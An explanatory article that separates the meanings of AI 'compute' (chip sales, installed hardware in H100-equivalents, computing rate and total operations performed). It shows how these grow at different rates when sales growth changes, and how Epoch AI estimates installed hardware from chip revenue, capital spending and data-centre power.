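# Compute as a flow and as a stock: the rate of AI computation, the total performed, and what each says about AI progress

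## Four quantities that are all called compute

Compute is the arithmetic that computers do to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The word also refers to the hardware that does the arithmetic. Researchers, companies and governments treat compute as one of the main measures of AI progress, but the quantity they report may be the chips sold in a quarter, the hardware at work in data centres, the speed at which that hardware calculates, or the total arithmetic it has done up to some date. These quantities have different units and can grow at different rates, so a statement such as "compute tripled last year" is ambiguous unless it specifies which quantity tripled.

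Computation is measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An operation is commonly called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation; floating point is the format in which computers usually store numbers that are not whole. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introduction to the subject with data to mid-2021, compares a number of operations to a distance. Finding the quickest route between two places might take 10 million operations, but the time this takes also depends on the computer, just as the time a trip takes depends on the vehicle as well as the length of the road.

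Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for good values of these parameters. The computer runs examples through the network, measures how far off the output is, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats. Before a large training run, developers carry out experiments, which are trial runs to compare designs and settings. Spending on experiments can be hard to separate from spending on training in a company's accounts. When Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, examined the 2024 compute bill of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, it combined the two as $5 billion of research and development spending because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates them.

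Inference is running a trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question. *Transformative AI and Compute* ranks training far above inference in the computation it requires, while OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that most neural-network computation at the time went into inference. Both can be true, because the ranking depends on whether one counts operations per run or per year. Training a model takes vastly more operations than using it once, but people may use a popular model millions of times a day, so inference can take more operations over a year.

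Computation is only an input to AI, and the usual reason for judging progress by it is that the alternatives are worse. OpenAI listed algorithms, data and computation as the factors that drive AI progress, and noted that the quality of algorithms and data is difficult to track. Computation is much easier to track because anyone who knows the chips and the duration of a training run can estimate its operations. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. More computation also seemed to lead predictably to better performance, at least within many domains. *Transformative AI and Compute* adds a historical argument from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed in 2019 that building human knowledge into AI systems tends to help for a while, but that general methods which use more computation then overtake it. However, a count of operations doesn't measure how well they were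 used. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, was a breakthrough even though it took less computation than earlier systems.

### Stocks, flows and the chain from chips to operations

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, and a flow is an amount per unit of time. If a taxi firm buys 20 cars a year, its purchases are a flow that adds to a stock, the fleet, which now has 100 cars. The fleet drives 5 million kilometres a year. This is also a flow, and it adds to a second stock, the 30 million kilometres that the firm's cars have covered since it opened. If the firm buys no cars next year, the fleet can still drive 5 million kilometres and add them to that total.

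AI computing has the same structure, with chips for cars and operations for kilometres. The chain holds two flows and two stocks:

| Quantity | Kind | Unit | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales, S | flow of hardware | H100e per quarter | number of chips sold × peak speed relative to an H100 |
| Installed base, K | stock of hardware | H100e | sum of all past S, less hardware awaiting installation and hardware retired |
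| Computing rate, R | flow of computation | operations per year | K × p × u |
| Total computation, T | stock of computation | operations | sum of R over all the time so far |

The unit H100e, or H100-equivalent, is used because chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to be informative. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates, converts other chips by dividing their peak speed by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Speed here means the number of dense operations on 8-bit numbers that a chip can do per second. 8-bit is a short, imprecise number format that is good enough for much AI work, and "dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Epoch AI chose this format because the large developers now use it widely.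 It expects other formats to give similar results in most cases, because peak speed usually rises in proportion as the numbers get shorter.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show how much the weighting matters. In the first quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20 chips, a model slowed down for the Chinese market, and about 329,000 H100 and H200 chips. But in H100e, the H20 sales came to 54,000, a sixth of the H100 and H200 figure.

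The conversion is based on chips' rated specifications, and Epoch AI calls the result an imperfect proxy. For example, the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the original H100 has 80, but the H200 still counts as one H100e because its rated speed is the same. Memory matters in practice because a chip's arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory, and they sit idle when the connection is too slow.

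The installed base is the sum of past chip sales, minus chips that owners have retired because they wore out or became uneconomic, and minus chips that are not yet running. A new chip has to be delivered to a data centre, installed and connected to power, and the time this takes after the sale is the deployment lag. The lag makes a large difference at present because so much of the hardware is new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. About 16 million of these were operational at that date if the lag is one quarter, but only about 12 million if it is two.

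Converting hardware to computation requires p, the peak speed of an H100, and u, the utilisation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the peak at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, one H100e performs about 6.2 × 10²² operations in a year (about 31.6 million seconds), an amount called an H100e-year. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that the hardware actually performs. It falls below 100% when chips wait for data or for each other, stand idle, or break. In 2018, OpenAI typically assumed 33% utilisation for the GPUs in a training run when it had no better figure. The computing rate is K × p × u, and total computation is that rate added up from the beginning until now.

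In an invented example of the chain, manufacturers sell a million H100e in each of four quarters and none in the fifth. Every chip starts running as soon as it is sold, none breaks, and utilisation stays at one third, so each million H100e performs about 5.2 × 10²⁷ operations per quarter.

| Quarter | Chip sales (million H100e) | Installed base (million H100e) | Computing rate (10²⁷ operations per quarter) | Total computation (10²⁷ operations) |
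|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 20.8 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 20.8 | 72.8 |

Over the first four quarters, sales stay flat while the computing rate quadruples and total computation rises tenfold. In the fifth quarter, chip sales collapse, but the computing rate stays at its peak and total computation grows by another 40%. "Compute has stopped growing" and "compute is still growing fast" are both fair descriptions of that quarter. A milder version of this could happen in the real world. Epoch AI points out that the stock of AI hardware could keep growing for years even if spending on it went flat.

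### Why computation cannot be saved up

The word "stock" is misleading in one respect, because the owner of a data centre holds the capacity to compute from now on and cannot store what goes unused. An oil company that pumps less than it could this year still has the oil in the ground. But if a thousand H100s stand idle for an hour, about 7 × 10²¹ possible operations are lost, since the chips cannot run at double speed tomorrow to make up for it.

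Nobody can draw on total computation either. A company that performed 10²⁸ operations over the past three years cannot reuse them in its next training run, which will need chips, electricity and time. Only the products of past operations remain. Training produces parameters, which their owner can easily copy and run for as long as anyone wants. Experiments produce findings, such as that a design does not work. Inference produces text, code or images, some of which people keep and most of which they probably look at once. T is therefore like an odometer reading, a record of past activity, and the significance of a high total depends on how well the products of old computation hold their value.

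This is also why the choice between the rate and the total matters. The total, T, is a natural measure to track if AI progress mostly builds on the accumulated results of earlier work. The rate, R, is the better guide if progress mostly depends on what developers can train and test this year, in which case a long history of computing gives no advantage to someone who has few chips now.

### What the word means in actual sources

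Units usually distinguish a rate from an amount, since only a rate is given per second. But abbreviations can be misleading. The petaFLOP/s-day, the unit in which OpenAI reported training runs in 2018, looks like a rate but is an amount. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a day at that rate comes to 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 10²⁰. OpenAI compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, an amount of energy that is also expressed as a rate multiplied by a time. The H100e-year works the same way and equals about 720 petaFLOP/s-days.

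"FLOPS" with a capital S is worse, because writers use it both for "operations" and for "operations per second". OpenAI's own appendix uses it both ways, giving a graphics card's speed as 1.54 TFLOPS and the amount of computation needed to pass one image through a network as 0.75 GFLOPS. The context makes the meaning clear there, but somebody who copies such a figure into a spreadsheet can easily be off by a factor equal to the number of seconds in a training run. OpenAI also counted any addition or multiplication as one operation whatever the precision of the numbers, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

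Training compute is the total number of operations that went into one model's parameters, over a few days or months. It is a small part of T. For example, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second. OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation. Multiplying the number of cards, peak speed, time and utilisation gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days. OpenAI also counted the operations directly, from the size of the network and the number of images it processed, and got 0.0054. A single H100 at peak speed could in theory perform the same amount of training compute in about four minutes, because its rate is higher.

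OpenAI's analysis was the best-known early attempt to turn such figures into a trend, and it tracked only the largest single training runs. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017, these grew by a factor of more than 300,000, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the old pace of the chip industry, would have given a factor of seven. OpenAI chose single runs because it thought their compute was more likely to correlate with the power of the best models than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre. It rightly warned that compute per model "differs greatly from total bulk compute". OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, and a developer can use more chips by moving a larger part of its existing hardware into one run. The largest runs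 could therefore grow much faster than the world's installed base.

The 3.4-month doubling time also did not last. Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when a 3.4-month doubling time would have produced about ten doublings. *Transformative AI and Compute*, using a larger set of 57 systems, found a doubling time of 3.6 months for OpenAI's original period, close to OpenAI's figure, and 6.2 months for 2012 to mid-2021. These findings are consistent with OpenAI's data, but the 3.4-month figure describes only the largest runs during the period OpenAI studied. People who quote it as the growth rate of "AI compute" in general are wrong about both the quantity and the period.

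Recent writing has more often been about hardware, where ordinary verbs and adjectives cause the confusion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute the leading developers use for research, training and inference. The figures are in H100e, so they measure the hardware available to a developer, a share of K, although "use" suggests operations performed. For OpenAI, the estimate is about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 a year before. OpenAI had that much hardware only in December, so multiplying 1.7 million H100e by one year overstates its computation in 2025. If the hardware grew at a steady percentage rate, the average over the year was about 0.9 million, and the result is almost twice too high even before accounting for utilisation.

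"Cumulative" causes similar confusion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced that "cumulative global AI compute capacity" had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Epoch AI adds up the chips that manufacturers have sold or delivered, counting each at its peak speed whether or not it is running. A hurried reader may mistake the figure for the total computation performed so far. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported it as "global computing capacity", which drops the confusing adjective but makes it easier to forget that some of these chips were not yet installed in a data centre.

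An older Epoch AI data set on Nvidia chips has a column headed "Cumulative FLOP/s". The "/s" shows that the column measures capacity. The entry for Volta, a chip generation that came out in 2017, drops from 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 2022 to 8.1 × 10¹⁹ in late 2023, presumably because old chips went out of service. This drop also shows that the column measures capacity, since a running total of operations can never fall.

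The hardest example is a widely quoted figure from Epoch AI, that "total available computing capacity" from AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times per year since 2022. The phrase describes a stock of hardware, K, but according to the method section, Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the number of H100e sold in each quarter, which is S. It then reported the slope of that curve, 3.3 times per year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1, doubling time 7 months), as the growth of capacity.

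This is harmless if sales have grown at a constant rate for long enough, because the cumulative total then grows at the same rate as sales. Otherwise the two growth rates differ, and they already seem to differ slightly. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that in 2025 the global stock tripled while newly installed hardware grew 2.7-fold. The deployment lag affects the estimated level more than the growth rate, since a constant lag only shifts the curve to the right. With a lag of two quarters, an estimate of 20 million H100e would overstate working hardware by two thirds, but the slope would be about right. The figure does not account for utilisation. If owners had run their chips twice as hard in 2025 as in 2022, or left half of them switched off, the computing rate would have grown at a very different pace from the hardware, but the sales data would be the same.

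## How the rate and the total move apart when growth changes

As with chip sales and the installed base, the computing rate and total computation grow by the same yearly factor if growth has been steady for long enough. Either measure can then be used in place of the other. When the growth factor changes, the two no longer grow at the same pace.

### Steady growth

Suppose the number of operations the world performs each year has grown by a factor of g annually for a long time. If the world performed C operations in the past year, it performed C/g the year before, C/g² the year before that, and so on, for a total of C / (1 − 1/g). The past year's share of all computation so far is therefore 1 − 1/g, which is 60% if g is 2.5.

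The total also has a simple relation to the current computing rate, R. With smooth exponential growth,

T = R / ln g,

where ln g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For g = 2.5 the logarithm is about 0.92, so T equals 1.09 years of computation at the current rate. In other words, the world's present hardware could repeat all past AI computation in about 13 months.

| Yearly growth factor, g | Doubling time | Share of the total from the past year | Time to repeat the total at the current rate |
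|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 25 months | 29% | 36 months |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 60% | 13 months |
| 3.3 | 7 months | 70% | 10 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 75% | 9 months |

The first row shows roughly the old pace of the chip industry, at which most of the total is more than a year old. At the growth rates of recent years, most of the computation in the total was performed very recently.

The formula also applies to hardware. If S is the yearly rate of chip sales and no chip has retired yet, the installed base is K = S / ln g. With constant utilisation, sales, installed base, computing rate and total computation then all grow by the same factor, so forecasters can measure one of the four and infer the growth of the rest. But a trend that fits one also fits the others, so finding out which of them drives AI progress requires data from periods when growth changes.

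### Slowing growth

Total computation, T, increases by R per year, so its growth rate is R/T. When the growth of R slows, T is still small relative to R because it accumulated while R was growing faster. R/T therefore starts high and falls gradually.

The delay is longer when measured from chip sales, because sales accumulate into the stock of installed chips, and the computation those chips perform accumulates into the total. Suppose sales have long grown 6-fold per year and their growth suddenly slows to 2.5-fold. If no chips are retired and utilisation stays constant, the yearly growth factors are as follows.

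| Year after the slowdown | Chip sales | Installed base | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

In the first year after growth slows, analysts could accurately report that "compute" grew by a factor of 2.5, 3.9 or 5, depending on what they measured. By the third year, the three growth factors are close again. If growth speeds up instead, their order reverses, and the change appears first in sales and last in total computation.

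### The slowdown after 2023

The 6 and the 2.5 in this example come from real chip sales. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that quarterly additions of computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. In 2023 they had grown roughly 6-fold, as companies bought Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Summed over all chip types, Epoch AI's earlier quarterly estimates rise from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later.

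Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3 is an average from 2022 to 2025, so it includes the surge of 2023, while the newer figure of 2.5 starts after the surge. The different starting dates alone could explain most of the gap, so the lower figure does not show that growth has slowed.

The installed base followed sales with the expected delay. According to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, cumulative sales since the start of 2022 were about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 6.9 million a year later. That growth factor of 4.4 is somewhat too high, because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei only begin in 2024. In 2025 the base roughly tripled to about 20 million, close to the factor of 2.9 in the second row of the table.

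AI hardware additions grew 2.7-fold in 2025, but the total computation ever performed must have grown by a larger factor. If every chip started work when it was sold and utilisation stayed constant, the chips sold since 2022 could have performed about 4.7 million H100e-years by the end of 2024 and 18 million by the end of 2025, 3.8 times as much. Including chips from before 2022 would lower this factor somewhat, but probably not below 3.

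Epoch AI saw some evidence that sales growth had slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

A lull of this kind is plausible because sales in H100e equal the money buyers spend multiplied by the performance they get per dollar, and performance per dollar rises in spurts. Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar of newly sold AI chips rose by only 6% per year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the H100. (This estimate weights operations by the length of the numbers, so it doesn't match H100e exactly.) Even if spending grew at a constant rate, growth in H100e sales would appear to slow at the end of each generation.

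The sales figures published in November support the lull explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier. Growth in the same quarter of 2025 was 66%, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ Fears*. If performance per dollar had not improved since 2025, a 110% increase in revenue would mean 2.1 times as much hardware. A 20% improvement would be enough to bring this to 2.5. The calculation is rough because data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment.

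Shipments from Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, also rose. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts them at 2 million H100e in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. That is about half of what all the tracked manufacturers sold in the third quarter of 2025. One quarter of data from two suppliers isn't enough to establish a trend, but a lasting slowdown looks less likely than it did in October.

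Epoch AI's newest growth figure for compute capacity, from 18 November 2026, is a factor of 2.6 per year. It makes little difference here whether "capacity" means the installed base or the latest additions, because their growth rates should have nearly converged by the third year after the slowdown.

### Flat sales

If sales stop growing but do not fall, the installed base keeps rising by the same amount every year. After t years it is

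K = K₀ + S × t,

where K₀ is the base at the start. The base grows in a straight line, and the computing rate grows with it. Total computation is the area under that line:

T = T₀ + p × u × (K₀ × t + S × t²/2).

The last term contains the square of time. In the hypothetical example of four quarters with equal sales and a base that started at zero, the total computation performed by the end of each quarter was in the proportions 1, 3, 6 and 10.

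Epoch AI estimates a total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 6.9 million sold by the end of 2024 leaves about 13 million for 2025, while multiplying the 5.3 million of 2024 by the estimated growth factor of 2.7 gives 14 million. The following table uses 13.5 million for 2025 and compares four possible courses for 2026. It leaves out the deployment lag and retirements, and it counts computation in H100e-years at peak speed. Accounting for utilisation would reduce all of these amounts in the same proportion, so the growth factors would not change.

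| Sales in 2026 | Chips sold (million H100e) | Installed base at end of 2026 (million H100e) | Growth of base | Computation in 2026 (million H100e-years) | Growth of total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times those of 2025 | 34 | 54 | 2.7 | 34 | 2.9 |
| Same as in 2025 | 13.5 | 33.5 | 1.7 | 27 | 2.5 |
| Half of those in 2025 | 7 | 27 | 1.3 | 23 | 2.3 |
| None | 0 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 2.1 |

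In the flat case, the base grows by about two thirds over the year, from 20 million to 33.5 million H100e. It averages about 27 million, so it can perform about 27 million H100e-years of computation that year. All the chips sold since 2022 could have performed only 18 million H100e-years before that year, so the total rises to 45 million. Including computation from chips sold before 2022 would make the growth factors in the last column slightly smaller.

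The last column varies much less than the first. The total almost triples with sales of 34 million and roughly doubles with none. Purchases in 2025 had already determined much of the growth in 2026, because the base averaged only about 13 million H100e over 2025 but reached 20 million by the end of the year. The deployment lag strengthens this effect, since many of the chips from late 2025 would first be used in 2026. With a lag of one quarter, total computation would grow 2.8-fold in the flat case.

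Percentage growth then declines each year. If sales stayed at 13.5 million, total computation would grow 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, and the installed base would grow by 40% and then 29%.

The base stops growing in a straight line when the first large purchases wear out. If sales stay flat at S chips per year and every chip lasts L years, the base levels off at S × L, because each year's sales then only replace the chips that retire. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's AI chips at probably 3 to 6 years. At 13.5 million H100e per year, a five-year life gives a ceiling of about 68 million, which the base would reach around the end of 2029. Lifespans of 3 to 6 years give ceilings of 40 to 81 million. The computing rate would level off at the same time as the base, and total computation would then grow in a straight line instead of a curve.

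Flat sales are also a more severe assumption than flat spending. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective per year, and its later estimate, for the average dollar spent since 2023, is 49%. A constant budget would buy 1.3 to 1.5 times as much hardware each year as the year before. For sales in H100e to stay flat, spending would have to fall by a quarter to a third per year.

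### Falling sales

If chip sales fall, the installed base grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as sales exceed retirements. Chips that retire this year were sold several years ago, when sales were far smaller, so the base can grow for years while sales decline.

Suppose sales fall by 20% per year from 2025 on, and every chip lasts five years. The installed base still more than doubles, to about 45 million H100e at the end of 2028. It stays there during 2029, because new purchases barely replace the chips bought in 2024, which retire that year. In 2030 the 13.5 million H100e bought in 2025 retire, buyers add only 4.4 million, and the base shrinks to about 36 million. The base starts to shrink five years after sales peak, and the total computation performed keeps growing even then.

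People find this kind of reasoning hard. In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave graduate students at MIT a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch how the amount of water in the tub would change. The patterns were simple, but fewer than half of the students answered correctly.

A common explanation is that people use a "correlation heuristic", expecting a stock to follow the pattern of its flow. After a bad quarter for chip sales, AI developers would still have more hardware than before unless more chips were retired than sold, but someone using this heuristic would conclude that they had less. Total computation is probably even harder to judge than the bathtub, because sales accumulate into a stock of hardware, and the computation that hardware performs accumulates into the total.

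The rate of computation can also fall without any change in hardware, for example if developers pause training. The total would still grow, but more slowly.

### When retired chips matter

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. It argues that the past two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever, so the exact retirement dates of older chips matter little. Its quarterly estimates support this, since about 92% of the hardware sold from 2022 to 2025 was sold in 2024 and 2025. However, the argument depends on fast growth.

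With steady growth by a factor g and a fixed life of L years, the share of all hardware ever sold that is still in service is

1 − 1/gᴸ.

The fraction 1/gᴸ is the share that has retired. It is also the share of current sales that replaces retired chips, because sales L years ago were 1/gᴸ of today's.

| Yearly growth of sales | In service if chips last 3 years | In service if chips last 5 years | In service if chips last 6 years |
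|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 64% | 81% | 87% |
| 2.5 | 94% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 3.3 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

If chips last five years, using cumulative sales as the installed base overstates it by 0.3% when growth is 3.3-fold a year and by 23% when growth is 1.4-fold. Growth would be about 1.4-fold if spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at their recent pace. The lifespan also matters more when growth is slow. Raising it from three years to six increases the share still in service by 23 percentage points at 1.4-fold growth, but by less than 3 points at 3.3-fold growth.

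In each row the base still grows as fast as sales, and retirements only lower its level. They reduce the growth rate only during the transition from one row to another, while the retired share is rising. Growth shrinks an old generation's share of the base well before its chips retire. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's total computing power had grown 2.3-fold per year since 2019, and that at this pace older generations make up less than half of it around four years after their introduction. At 2.3-fold growth, everything sold up to a given date is half of the stock ten months later. A generation may be on sale for about three years before those ten months begin, which gives a total close to Epoch AI's four years.

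Retirements would also take time to become important after a slowdown. If sales grew only 1.4-fold per year from 2026 on and chips lasted five years, about 4% of the hardware sold since 2022 would be out of service at the end of 2029. A year later, when the chips sold in 2025 had also been retired, the share would be 9%, less than half of the 19% that the formula for steady growth gives.

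## Estimating how much AI hardware is installed

No company or government publishes a count of the world's working AI chips, so researchers estimate the installed base, K, from chipmakers' revenue, their customers' capital spending, and the electrical power of data centres. Converting dollars or watts into H100e requires assumptions about prices or power use, which cause most of the uncertainty.

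Epoch AI keeps three related datasets. If Nvidia sells a chip to the cloud company Oracle, which rents it to OpenAI, the chip counts as an Nvidia sale in *AI Chip Sales*, as Oracle's property in the AI Chip Owners explorer, and as OpenAI's compute in the AI Chip Users explorer. Adding figures from different datasets would count the same hardware more than once.

### From chip sales

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into computing and networking. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from the computing part, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits this revenue by chip model, mostly using Nvidia's comments on its earnings, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to get the number of chips. It then multiplies that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100 to get H100 equivalents (H100e).

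The last quarter of that fiscal year is a good example because Nvidia was selling two generations at once. Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, about 33% of the total, so the total was about $33 billion. The H20, the slower chip for China, made up about 13% of sales. The rest was almost all Hopper-generation H100s and H200s. The following table uses the middle of each price range.

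| Chip | Revenue ($ billion) | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 11 | $37,200 | 296,000 | 2.53 | 748,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 17.7 | $28,200 | 628,000 | 1 | 628,000 |
| H20 | 4.3 | $12,200 | 352,000 | 0.15 | 53,000 |
| Total | 33 | | 1.28 million | | 1.43 million |

Blackwell accounted for a third of the revenue but more than half of the computing power, so the estimate of total computing power depends a good deal on the split between chip models.

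Price is the weakest assumption, because Nvidia doesn't publish what it charges and large customers negotiate. The price ranges are $33,000 to $42,000 for Blackwell and $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024. The total for the quarter would be 1.62 million H100e if all three prices were at the bottom of their ranges, and 1.26 million if they were at the top. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip because the sale includes the server's other parts. You et al. think that other firms assemble most servers, so their only adjustment for this is to widen the price ranges a little.

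Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, which provides a check on these estimates. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper figure is the weaker test because the team adjusted the model to bring it closer to Nvidia's. After they fixed a programming error, the model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions slightly to lower the number. The Blackwell figure is a better test, and it is about 15% too low.

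Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes more steps, because Google buys them from Broadcom and neither company publishes the number. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% came from custom processors, and roughly 90% of that, or about $12 billion, probably came from Google. To convert this revenue into a number of chips, You and colleagues estimate the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the estimated manufacturing cost. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. In January 2026, they revised their assumptions about margins and when Google bought each TPU model. This raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their estimated total computing power by 36%. These assumptions now apply to far more revenue, because Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in one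 quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

The estimates for Amazon are weaker because Amazon designs its Trainium chips for its own data centres, so there are no chip sales to divide by a price. The estimates start from two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them. You and colleagues guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips and put the total at 2 to 3 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's work on chip users notes that Amazon has since disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. Some of the difference could be chips that were waiting for installation, but the guess was probably too high. The gap between 1.4 million chips and the central estimate of 2.5 million is about 0.7 million H100e, which is a large error for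 Amazon but less than 4% of a world total of 20 million H100e.

For Huawei there is no usable revenue figure either, and the estimates combine figures from outside analysts who disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, the bank Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department only 200,000. The chips' speed is also uncertain. Published figures for one common model, the 910B, range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the newer 910C has no published 8-bit speed. You et al. estimate 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The interval is probably too narrow, given how much the sources disagree.

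The Commerce Department's count would be about 150,000 H100e, far below the lower end of the interval. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would explain part of the gap.

### From investment

Economists often estimate a stock of machines by adding up what firms invested and subtracting what wore out. For AI hardware the formula is

K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t−1) + new hardware,

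where δ is the share of last year's hardware that drops out during the year. New hardware equals capital spending, multiplied by the share that goes to AI servers, divided by the cost per H100e.

Capital spending also pays for land, buildings, cooling and power supply, so an estimate of installed hardware has to exclude them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware of xAI's Colossus at $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per H100e. Epoch AI puts the entire capital cost of New Carlisle, one of the two Amazon campuses, at about $35 billion for 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 each. If hardware cost the same per H100e at both sites, it would make up roughly 70% of New Carlisle's capital cost. Dividing the full $35 billion by $35,000 would then give a million H100e, 43% too many. The 70% is uncertain, though, because New Carlisle uses Trainium2 chips,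 which are probably much cheaper than H100s.

Google is a useful test case because sales data give an independent figure for its hardware. It owned about 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 and spent about $92 billion on capital goods in 2025. If 70% of that spending, or $64 billion, went to AI servers, it would have bought 1.8 million H100e at Colossus prices. But a server with Blackwell chips cost about $44,000 to $49,000 per chip in 2025, or roughly $18,000 per H100e. At that price, the same money would have bought 3.6 million H100e. The table shows the resulting stock at the end of 2025, in millions of H100e.

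| Cost per H100e | δ = 0 | δ = 1/6 | δ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| $18,000 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

Epoch AI's estimate from chip purchases is 4.98 million, with a 90% interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million. The lower row is close to this, partly because two errors offset each other. Most of Google's new capacity was TPUs, which cost it only about $4,300 per H100e before servers and networking, and this makes the row's figure too low. Much of Google's capital spending had nothing to do with AI chips, which makes the figure too high.

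The cost per H100e is the weakest assumption here because it differs between buyers and falls quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold per year from 2019 to 2025 while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought about 30% more performance each year.

Because most of the hardware in the table was new, the choice of δ matters far less there than it would if Google's purchases stopped growing. At a constant 3.6 million H100e per year, the stock would eventually level off at 3.6 million / δ, which is about 22 million H100e if δ is one sixth and 11 million if it is one third.

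For computing power, δ should be the share of chips that stop working or that their owners switch off. Depreciation in company accounts tracks the cost of the chips instead. A company that writes off a $6 billion cluster over six years records a cost of $1 billion per year, yet the chips run as fast in the fifth year as in the first. Because chips last three to six years and most of the fleet is under two years old, δ is probably close to zero.

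### From electrical power

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into amounts of hardware, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales outside China, after allowing for the lag between sale and deployment. This is plausible because OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips and rented them on long contracts.

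An H100 needs about 1,275 watts including its share of the server, and about 1,450 watts with other computing equipment such as network switches. A Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis, but counts as 2.53 H100e. By the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell. That combination uses 4,240 watts and provides 4.01 H100e, or 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older A100 chips, gives 1.74 million.

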